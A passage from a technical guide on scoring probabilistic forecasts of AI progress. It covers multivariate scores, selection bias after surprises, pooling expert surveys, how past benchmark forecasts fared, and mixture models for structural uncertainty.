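| 0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
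| 14 | 32.9 | 14.6 |

If the grader scored the intervals one by one and added up the penalties, both forecasters would get the figures in the middle column.

The log score needs a density for the whole combination, which few forecasters can write down. The energy score needs only simulated futures, each with a value for every benchmark:

$$\text{ES}(F,x) = E\lVert X-x\rVert - \tfrac12 E\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

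This is the CRPS with straight-line distance in place of the absolute difference, and X, X′ and x are now lists with one value per benchmark. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) describes the score as strictly proper and gives formulas for computing it from samples. The grader should first put all benchmarks on comparable scales, or the one with the largest numbers will largely determine the distance.

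The energy score responds only weakly to dependence between errors. Suppose the errors on two benchmarks each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A forecaster who gets each benchmark's distribution right but assumes the errors are independent has an expected energy score of 0.87, against 0.84 for the true joint forecast. Under the log score, the gap between the same two forecasts is 0.51. The two scores are on different scales, and *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) warns that a small relative change doesn't prove that a score discriminates badly, because the noise in the score matters too.

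*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) presents the variogram score as a complement that is more sensitive to dependence between outcomes. The score compares the gaps between pairs of outcomes with the gaps expected under the forecast. If one cause raises every benchmark by the same amount, the gaps don't change, so the score doesn't penalize a forecast for missing the rise. A grader of AI forecasts should therefore never use it alone.

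Joint scoring also reduces the reward for gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hidden fair coin that decides whether a whole series of later coins lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an average log penalty of 0.69 per question. One who always says two thirds gets 0.64 if the later coins favour heads and 0.87 if they don't. Gambling is worse on average, but if some forecasters bet on each side, those who guessed correctly will beat the one who said 50%, by about 5.7 points on average over 100 questions.

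An honest joint forecast gives half its weight to each kind of series, so its total penalty can exceed the winner's by at most ln 2, or about 0.7. Even that small gap is enough to lose a contest, so a ranking from one period is weak evidence of who forecasts best. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods, with different forecast dates as well as different outcomes, so that no single event affects them all.

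### What pairs of outcomes can reveal

Scores for single outcomes can't reward forecasters for honestly reporting how much they doubt their own probabilities. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) found that pairs of outcomes can reveal part of that doubt. In the earlier example, two forecasters each gave a 10% chance that a horizon would exceed 100 hours. One was sure of the 10% figure, while the other got it by averaging 1% for a steady trend (90% likely) and 91% for a break (10% likely).

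A scorer can ask both forecasters for the probability that two systems, drawn independently from whichever trend holds, will both exceed 100 hours. The sure forecaster should say 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The doubtful one should say 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or 8.3%. The difference, 0.073, is the variance of the doubtful forecaster's probabilities across the two trends, so their standard deviation is 0.27. If both systems do exceed 100 hours, the log penalty is 4.6 for the sure forecaster and 2.5 for the doubtful one.

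Johnson and colleagues proved that any predictor calibrated on pairs also gives the correct average and covariance of the true probabilities among the cases it can't tell apart. But pairs aren't enough to determine all the weights the forecaster puts on different probabilities.

They tested the idea on photographs that had each been labelled by more than fifty people, training networks to predict two randomly chosen people's labels at once. Their best network estimated its average squared error in the label probabilities at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. Disagreement among eight separately trained networks, a common measure of uncertainty, gave an estimate of 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053.

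The theorem has two conditions that are hard to meet in AI forecasting. First, the pair must be two independent draws from the same process for the same case, such as two people labelling one photograph. Two companies' systems are a poor substitute because companies copy each other's methods, which makes outcomes agree even when the forecaster knows the trend exactly. Second, the predictor must be calibrated on pairs. Checking this takes many cases, and AI has only one history. A pair question is still worth asking because its outcome can be observed and scored with a proper scoring rule, but one outcome can't show that the forecaster's uncertainty was well judged.

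### Judging forecasters only after a surprise

After a sudden jump in AI capability, people look for whoever predicted it. That search favours forecasters who always predict jumps. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecast was the best possible given the available information. Another ignored that information and always gave the long-run distribution. An "extremist" took the best forecast and shifted it upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. They compared average scores on all outcomes and on roughly the highest 5%:

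| Forecast | CRPS, all | Log score, all | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores far worse overall but best on the top 5% of outcomes. The CRPS and log score are both proper, but selecting cases by their outcomes makes them improper. If only outcomes above a threshold count, a forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing a distribution that lies entirely above the threshold. The effect is weaker when outcomes are easy to predict, because the best forecast is then close to the outcome even in extreme cases.

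Real forecasts show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over the whole period generally did poorly when they scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters. They also cite Denrell and Fang's study of a *Wall Street Journal* survey, in which economists who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Even sorting forecasts into groups by outcome and scoring each group separately introduces a bias, according to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023).

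To guard against this, the grader should fix the set of forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and then score all of them, including those for uneventful periods. The grader should record the forecasters, questions, target dates and scoring rule, and note which questions probably share a cause. If the forecasts are collected after the outcomes are known, the grader needs a selection rule that ignores results, such as taking every AI forecast that a given platform published in 2024. The grader can safely group forecasts by what they predicted, for example by comparing everyone who gave a jump at least a 20% chance, provided that the comparison includes the years without a jump.

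A grader who cares most about extreme outcomes can use a threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives more weight to errors in the probabilities of outcomes above a chosen level and remains proper. In the simulation, it again ranked the best possible forecast ahead of the extremist, at 0.018 against 0.575. But Lerch and colleagues found that such weighting rarely makes it easier to tell good forecasts from bad ones, so the ordinary scores on the complete set should come first.

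## Grade expert surveys and panels

Expert surveys and panels often give a grader a complete set of forecasts made before anyone knows the outcomes, because every participant answers the same questions within a few weeks. The grader needs a forecast distribution from each person, so the organisers should ask for several percentiles instead of one best guess. The grader pools these distributions into one, then scores the pool and each individual with the same proper scoring rule. The grader also scores a baseline, such as a trend fitted to the data available to participants when they answered.

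### Two ways to pool

Suppose two experts forecast the longest time horizon eighteen months from now. The first expects a steady doubling time and centres the forecast on 40 hours. The second expects doublings to speed up and centres theirs on 160 hours. Each gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings.

The grader can average probabilities. For every horizon y, the pool takes the mean of the chances that the two experts give to an outcome of at most y. The alternative is to average quantiles, which means taking the mean of the experts' 5th percentiles, then of their 6th, and so on:

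$$F_{\text{prob}}(y) = \tfrac12\big[F_1(y)+F_2(y)\big], \qquad F_{\text{quant}}^{-1}(\tau) = \tfrac12\big[F_1^{-1}(\tau)+F_2^{-1}(\tau)\big]$$

Averaging the experts' quantiles, measured in doublings, gives a single bell curve centred on 80 hours that is no wider than either expert's, with a 90% interval from 45 to 141 hours. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with peaks at 40 and 160 hours and a 90% interval from 26 to 250 hours, which is twice as wide in doublings. Each expert gives a 16% chance to a horizon between 57 and 113 hours. Averaging probabilities keeps that chance at 16%, while averaging quantiles raises it to 68%.

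The log penalties for four possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | First expert | Second expert | Averaged probabilities | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.2 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 80 hours | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 160 hours | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 320 hours | 18.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 8.2 |

These two experts disagree about the model. The first expects a steady trend, which would put the horizon near 40 hours, and the second expects an accelerating one, which would put it near 160. Averaging their quantiles puts almost all the probability on a third model with about half the acceleration. Averaging their probabilities produces a mixture forecast with half the weight on each expert's model, so its log penalty never exceeds the better expert's by more than ln 2, or about 0.7. Averaged quantiles have no such limit, and if the horizon turns out to be 320 hours, their penalty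 is six points higher than the second expert's.

Averaging quantiles works well when experts share a model and differ only because each estimated its constants from noisy data. If two experts both assume a straight-line trend and estimate doubling times of 5.5 and 6.5 months, 6 months is probably a better estimate than either.

Expert disagreement about AI often seems to be structural. Karger and Kuusela (2026) surveyed experts on the economic effects of AI and found that most of the variation in their answers came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

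### How wide the pool should be

The spread of the experts' centres affects how wide a pooled forecast ought to be. Let m₁ to m_n be the centres, m̄ their average and x the outcome. For any set of numbers,

$$(\bar m - x)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (m_i-x)^2 - \frac1n\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2$$

The first term on the right is the experts' average squared error. The second, written d² below, is the variance of their centres, which measures disagreement. Suppose every expert states a variance of s² and is calibrated, so that the average squared error over many questions is also s². The error of the pooled centre then has a variance of s² − d². Averaging the experts' quantiles gives a forecast with a variance of s², and averaging their probabilities gives one with a variance of s² + d². Both forecasts are too wide, especially the one from averaging probabilities.

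The result reverses if the experts are overconfident. If their average squared error is really s² + 2d², averaged probabilities have exactly the right variance and averaged quantiles are too narrow. A grader can find some overconfidence before any outcome is known. The left side of the equation can't be negative, so the average squared error must be at least d², and calibrated experts can't, over many questions, disagree by more than their stated uncertainty. In the example, d is 1 doubling and s is 0.5, so the experts' average squared error will be at least four times the s² they stated, whatever the outcome.

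In late 2024, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what share of competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) points out that no outcome could fall inside more than half of the intervals for this question, although anyone could have answered 0 to 100%. Some respondents were 90% confident that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while another gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion.

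One question with at most 50% coverage is weak evidence, since all respondents face the same outcome and can miss it together. But if every interval had a 90% chance of containing its outcome, a tenth of respondents would miss, averaged across questions, so half or more could miss on at most one question in five. Carlini found narrow ranges on all of the questions. He published his analysis before grading any of them, so his survey is evidence about the width of people's intervals but provides little evidence about whether they lean high or low.

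### Where outcomes fell in the forecast distributions

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question and gave full distributions. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first outcomes with them:

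| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (free-response contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (resistance to altered images) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were in the far upper tails of the forecasts. The other two were less surprising. Steinhardt judged the distributions by where the results fell and didn't calculate a proper score, but a log score would have penalized the far-tail results heavily. On MATH, the crowd still beat a forecast of no change from 6.9%, the best accuracy when the contest began.

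The MATH miss depended heavily on the date. Researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high a day earlier. A grader can reduce this dependence by asking about several dates, or by asking when a score will pass a threshold.

Hypermind's software also capped how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Carlini had a similar problem when he capped the answers to one question at $3 trillion and many respondents' answers for 2030 reached the cap. Organisers should let people state any distribution, or the grader may blame forecasters for a limit in the form.

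The cap can't explain the whole miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and no cap, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that 2026 forecast.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own distributions for the following June, with his reasoning, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that they fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasts closed a month later than Steinhardt's and Metaculus's, yet the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their MMLU median was 72.5%, while Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would give 74.2%. On MATH, Hypermind's forecasters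 did better than he did, with a narrower distribution that contained the result.

Percentiles like 41 and 66 make it easy to see which direction forecasts lean, because outcomes should fall above a calibrated forecaster's median half the time. As Steinhardt says, two percentiles are too few to show calibration.

### Against a baseline

Under the log score, a pool that averages the experts' probabilities never does worse than the experts do on average, because the negative logarithm is convex. The same holds under the CRPS for both ways of pooling. This arithmetic mostly explains why a crowd beats its average member, so it is more useful to compare the pool with a forecast from outside the group.

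In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. These covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, but that individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

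Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple algorithms are hard to beat on both. AI benchmark scores changed faster. A no-change forecast for MATH made in July 2022 would have been about 50%, and the score was nearly 20 points higher within a year.

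The same institute now surveys a larger group every month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. It also surveys the general public. In April and May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had reported was 1.5 hours, the institute asked what the longest would be by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median answer of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters.

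A trend baseline for the same date depends on the doubling time. If 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, the baseline is 3.5 hours with the 212-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025, and 5.8 hours with the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated from systems since 2023. The panel's medians match the older, slower trend. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so the experts' figure implied only about 10% more growth in the rest of the year.

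The panel's answers also fit together poorly. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, while even the slow trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of roughly three years, compared with seven months during 2026. Some panelists may have expected a slowdown or doubted that METR could measure such long horizons. A grader needs the individual answers to check whether the same people gave both forecasts.

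### Experts and superforecasters

Across all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. On AI the groups were further apart. The institute published the probability that each had given to what actually happened:

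| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures show which group was more surprised, but they aren't a proper score. The natural reading is that they are the probabilities forecasters gave to a benchmark result at least as high as the actual one. If so, a forecaster who predicted 100% on every benchmark would have got the best possible figure. Both groups clearly underestimated AI, the experts by less.

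Experts' advantage over superforecasters on AI may come partly from a general optimism about technology in their own field, and not only from knowing more. In climate technology, the median expert forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow.

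Steinhardt's follow-up also ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters, but on weaker grounds. The tournament had no question about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus expected in August 2023. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would end up above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would end up above the experts'. This comparison assumes that the Metaculus forecast was closer to the truth. The experts may also have done better only because they had heard about the jump in MATH scores from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters did not know about it in the tournament's first stage, when they put their 95th percentile for MATH at 55%.

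Sarma and colleagues want organisers to track how accurately each type of forecaster answers short-run AI questions and weight its longer-run forecasts accordingly. But in the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so weighting by accuracy would hardly have changed the pooled risk estimates. Equal weights are the safer default when there are only a handful of AI questions and several of them are about language models improving in the same two years.

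### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, ran a survey whose organisers graded only medians. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than a typical expert panel. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column shows how much of the actual rise the median forecast:

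| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of rise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
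| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from one system on five of the seven tasks, and untested newer systems might have scored higher.

The Cybench result was 20 points above the median forecast. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some respondents ignored the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was 7 points too high, partly because respondents expected scores to climb quickly towards a ceiling near 90%. Misses near a ceiling look small in percentage points, so it helps to compare them as odds of success. By that measure, the overestimate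 on SWE-bench Verified (a factor of 1.7) was about as large as the 12.6-point underestimate on OSWorld (a factor of 1.8).

Revenue was the largest miss, with a median forecast just over half the real figure. The survey form gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The right value for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The outdated starting value accounts for nearly half of the error, measured in doublings. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025 and the median forecast implied 3.4-fold.

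Respondents overestimated how much the public would care. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Respondents' median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its systems were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, and the 30% forecast accounts for most of that score.

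OpenAI announced its o3 system while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered before and after the announcement had different data, so a grader should split them by date and give each group its own baseline.

The organisers graded only medians, so nobody can calculate coverage from these results. The charts of answers in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) don't solve this, because the spread of individual answers measures d², the disagreement between people, and leaves out s², each person's own uncertainty. A grader who treats such a chart as a pooled forecast distribution will get a distribution that is too narrow. The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes.

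### Do experts underestimate AI progress?

The misses lean one way more clearly in some places than in others:

| Forecasts | What the grader compared with outcomes | Outcome above the forecast | Outcome below the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, 2022 | Distributions, by position | MATH, MMLU, video | Image robustness |
| Steinhardt's own, 2023 | Distributions, by percentile | MMLU | MATH, slightly |
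| Persuasion tournament | Distributions, with accuracy scores | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Olympiad | Climate technology |
| Survey of 421 people on 2025 | Medians | Cybench, OSWorld, revenue; RE-Bench and FrontierMath barely | SWE-bench Verified, public concern |
| LEAP | Medians | Hard coding problems | None so far |

LEAP's record is the newest evidence of underestimation. In late 2025 its median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that the set held only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A system with a true success rate of 20% on such problems would solve five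 or more about 16% of the time. This noise doesn't excuse the forecast, because the question was about the best score anyone records, and panelists had to allow for lucky scores.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2030. The median expert's answer was 20% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). That forecast's log penalty is 1.6 if the question resolves as yes and 0.2 if it resolves as no, compared with 0.7 either way for answering 50%. Averaging the experts' probabilities would reflect more of their disagreement than taking the median. For 2040, a quarter of them gave at most 30% and another quarter at least 81%.

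But the evidence that experts generally forecast too low is weaker than the list of surprises suggests. In the survey of 421 people, five of the seven numerical outcomes were above the median forecast. Seven coin tosses would give at least five heads 23% of the time, and two of those five outcomes were within 3% of the forecast. The tournament's four AI surprises probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they count as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. High surprises are also more likely on benchmarks, since a record score can only stay the same or rise.

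Some groups' forecasts were too high. A crowd of only 15 people in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* forecast a FrontierMath score of 65.7%, but the result was 40.7%. The same crowd's revenue forecast of $16.3 billion was as low as everyone else's. *AI 2027*, whose writers were among the most bullish forecasters, also predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year.

Most likely, general forecasters and broad expert panels have underestimated test scores in language, mathematics and coding since 2021, while people who follow AI closely and expect fast progress have been roughly right on scores and too low on revenue. A grader shouldn't raise every expert forecast by a fixed amount, because some forecasts, such as those of public concern and image robustness, were too high. Adding 20 points, the size of the Cybench underestimate, to the FrontierMath median would have turned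 a nearly perfect forecast into one 19 points too high.

Revisions offer another way to test a panel before outcomes are known. Nobody should be able to predict which way calibrated forecasters will revise next. LEAP asked its panel in mid-2025, and again nine months later, to rate on a ten-point scale the impact AI will have had by 2040. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One rise could be a fair response to a surprising year, but if the averages rise every time the survey is repeated, the panel has been reacting to progress it should have allowed for.

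## Add structural uncertainty to a forecast and test the result

If a panel's average keeps rising or a modeller's trend line keeps missing, the forecasts have left something out. Statisticians have several ways to allow in advance for a wrong model, each based on a different assumption. The METR trend of March 2025 is a good test case because its score is already known. Its forecast was a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.5. By November 2026 the horizon had doubled 4.75 times, which gave the forecast a log penalty of 6.4.

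### Two lines instead of one

A mixture forecast can average the distributions p_k of any number of curves, with weights w_k that add up to 1:

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(x), \qquad \operatorname{Var} = \sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$$

As with experts' averaged probabilities, the spread of the centres μ_k adds to the variance, and no single curve's interval includes that part.

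Suppose the forecaster had given half the weight to the old line and half to a faster line, centred on 5.25 doublings (a doubling time of about four months) with a standard deviation of 0.7. The mixture has a standard deviation of 1.28 doublings, and the gap between the lines accounts for more than three quarters of its variance. The mixture's 90% interval runs from 5 to 71 hours, compared with 4.5 to 14 hours for the old line alone.

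At the actual outcome, the mixture's density is

$$p(4.75) = 0.5\times 0.0017 + 0.5\times 0.442 = 0.222$$

so its log penalty is −ln 0.222, or 1.5, instead of 6.4. If the old trend had held exactly and the outcome had been 3.0, the mixture's penalty would have been 0.9 and the old line's 0.2. The mixture would have cost 0.7 points, which is almost exactly ln 2, the price of giving the right line only half the weight.

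Let P be the probability of the faster outcome. The mixture and the single line have the same expected penalty when the gain of 4.85 and the loss of 0.69 balance:

$$4.85\,P = 0.69\,(1-P) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{0.69}{4.85+0.69} \approx 0.125$$

Anyone who thought in March 2025 that the chance of such an acceleration was above one in eight should have preferred the mixture. The break-even depends on the scoring rule:

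| | Log score | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old line, outcome 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Mixture, outcome 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Old line, outcome 4.75 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Mixture, outcome 4.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Break-even chance of the faster outcome | 12% | 33% | 12% |

The CRPS penalizes a far miss less severely, so a forecaster needs a stronger belief in the faster line to justify giving it half the weight.

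These figures compare only two outcomes. Averaging over all outcomes under the two bell curves lowers the log-score break-even to about 6%, because the faster line often puts the horizon well beyond 4.75 doublings. The mixture scores worse than the old line for outcomes below about 16 hours, where the two bell curves cross, and better for outcomes above that.

The best weight on the faster line, though, is the forecaster's own probability for it. If that probability is one in eight, a weight of one eighth gives an expected log penalty of 0.67, against 0.99 for both the single line and the equal mixture.

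### The faster line and hindsight

The centre of 5.25 doublings is suspiciously close to the outcome. Nobody had a reason to pick that number in March 2025, although Kwa and colleagues had published a faster trend from the systems of 2024 alone, which implied 6.1 doublings. Replacing the convenient line with other candidates shows how much of the improvement survives:

| Line that shares the weight with the old trend | Centre | Standard deviation | Log penalty at 4.75 | Break-even |
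|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with hindsight | 5.25 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 2024-only trend, wide because it rests on six systems | 6.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 2024-only trend, narrower | 6.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 18% |
| Slowdown to a 14-month doubling time | 1.5 | 0.7 | 7.0 | None |

Most of the gain remains when the faster line comes from data the forecaster had. But a forecaster who had allowed only for a slowdown would have scored worse than the single line. A mixture protects against the alternatives it contains, so the forecaster needs a way to list them without guessing the direction of the surprise.

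One way to add structural uncertainty is to start from the mechanisms that could drive progress. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) connect the shape of future progress to its causes. If each further gain in capability takes exponentially more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), capability grows linearly. If gains are proportional to effective compute, growth is exponential. If AI speeds up its own research, growth could be hyperbolic, which in theory reaches infinity at a finite date, until frictions bend the curve into an S. They consider it impossible to say definitively which will happen. Listing mechanisms this way gives a forecaster both slower and faster curves, and something to watch for each, such as the share of research that AI does.

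### Setting the weights

In Bayesian model averaging, the past data D set the weights. Each model M_k starts with a prior probability, which the data then multiply by the probability the model gave them:

$$w_k = \frac{P(M_k)\,p(D\mid M_k)}{\sum_j P(M_j)\,p(D\mid M_j)}, \qquad p(D\mid M_k)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M_k)\,p(\theta\mid M_k)\,d\theta$$

The method assumes that one of the candidates is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to whichever candidate is closest to the truth, even if none is close. The weights also depend on the width of the prior on the constants θ. Doubling the width of a vague prior on one of a model's constants roughly halves that model's weight without changing how well it fits.

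Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have given the mixture the best log score on held-out data:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i \ln \sum_k w_k\,p_k(x_i\mid D_{-i})$$

where D₋ᵢ is the data without observation i. No candidate has to be true. Suppose a forecaster has ten past periods, and in each both the old line and the faster line above were on offer. The outcome was 3.0 doublings in seven periods and 4.75 in the other three. Bayesian averaging asks which line produced all ten outcomes, and favours the old line by about three billion to one. Stacking gives the old line 70%. If the next outcome is 4.75, the penalty is 6.4 with the Bayesian weights and 2.0 with the stacked ones.

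Stacking assumes that the future will resemble the held-out cases. For a forecast, those cases should therefore come after the data used for fitting, not from gaps within the record. Ten separate periods of 21 months would take more than 17 years, so stacking on AI trends has to rely on short horizons or on overlapping periods affected by the same surprises. With so little data, it is hard to improve on equal weights or openly stated judgements.

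### Keeping one model and widening it

Some forecasters have one model and no good rivals. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding a term for whatever the model gets wrong:

$$y_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here η is the model's output for inputs x and constants θ, ρ is a scale factor, ε is measurement noise and δ is the discrepancy, an unknown smooth function that the data help estimate. For a trend line, a simple discrepancy lets the growth rate drift at random. If the rate typically changes by τ doublings a year within a year, the drift adds τ²h³/3 to the variance of a forecast h years ahead. If τ is 0.5, this adds a standard deviation of 0.1 doublings after six months, 0.7 after 21 months and 3.2 after five years. This is far more realistic than the textbook band, which hardly widens over five years.

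Adding that discrepancy raises the standard deviation of the March 2025 forecast from 0.5 to 0.83 and lowers its log penalty from 6.4 to 3.0. If the old trend had held, the discrepancy would have raised the penalty by 0.5.

The weakness is τ, which sets the size of the discrepancy δ. Past data can inform δ over the period they cover, but beyond the last observation its size comes almost entirely from the forecaster's assumption. The data also can't fully separate θ from δ, because a slope that is slightly too low with a rising discrepancy fits the past as well as a steeper slope with no discrepancy.

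A forecaster can use past forecast errors instead of modeling the discrepancy, by adding to the new forecast the spread of errors from earlier forecasts made the same way and the same distance ahead. If the next error is no more likely than any past one to be the largest or the smallest, it falls within the range of n past errors with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). A 90% interval therefore requires 19 errors, and 19 separate periods of 21 months span about 33 years.

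A forecaster who uses errors from shorter forecasts has to choose how those errors grow with time. The back-test that restarted from each new METR record had a typical error of 0.39 doublings over steps that averaged about a month and a half. A 21-month forecast reaches 14 times as far. If errors grow with the square root of time, the typical error becomes 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 3. If they grow in proportion to time, as they do when the slope is wrong, it becomes 5.5 doublings, or a factor of 44. The forecaster can instead use errors from other technologies with longer records, such as computer chips, but then has to assume that AI trends break about as often as theirs.

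### Room for "none of these"

All these methods can fail in a way that the forecaster didn't list. An explicit component for "none of these models" gives a very wide distribution some weight ε, the chance that every listed model fails. Suppose this distribution is a bell curve centred on 3.0 doublings with a standard deviation of 3, so that its 90% interval runs from about 16 minutes to 250 hours. With a 10% weight, the log penalties are:

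| Outcome | Old line | Two lines | Two lines and 10% "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (no progress) | 18.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| 8 hours | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 27 hours | 6.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 256 hours | 50.2 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

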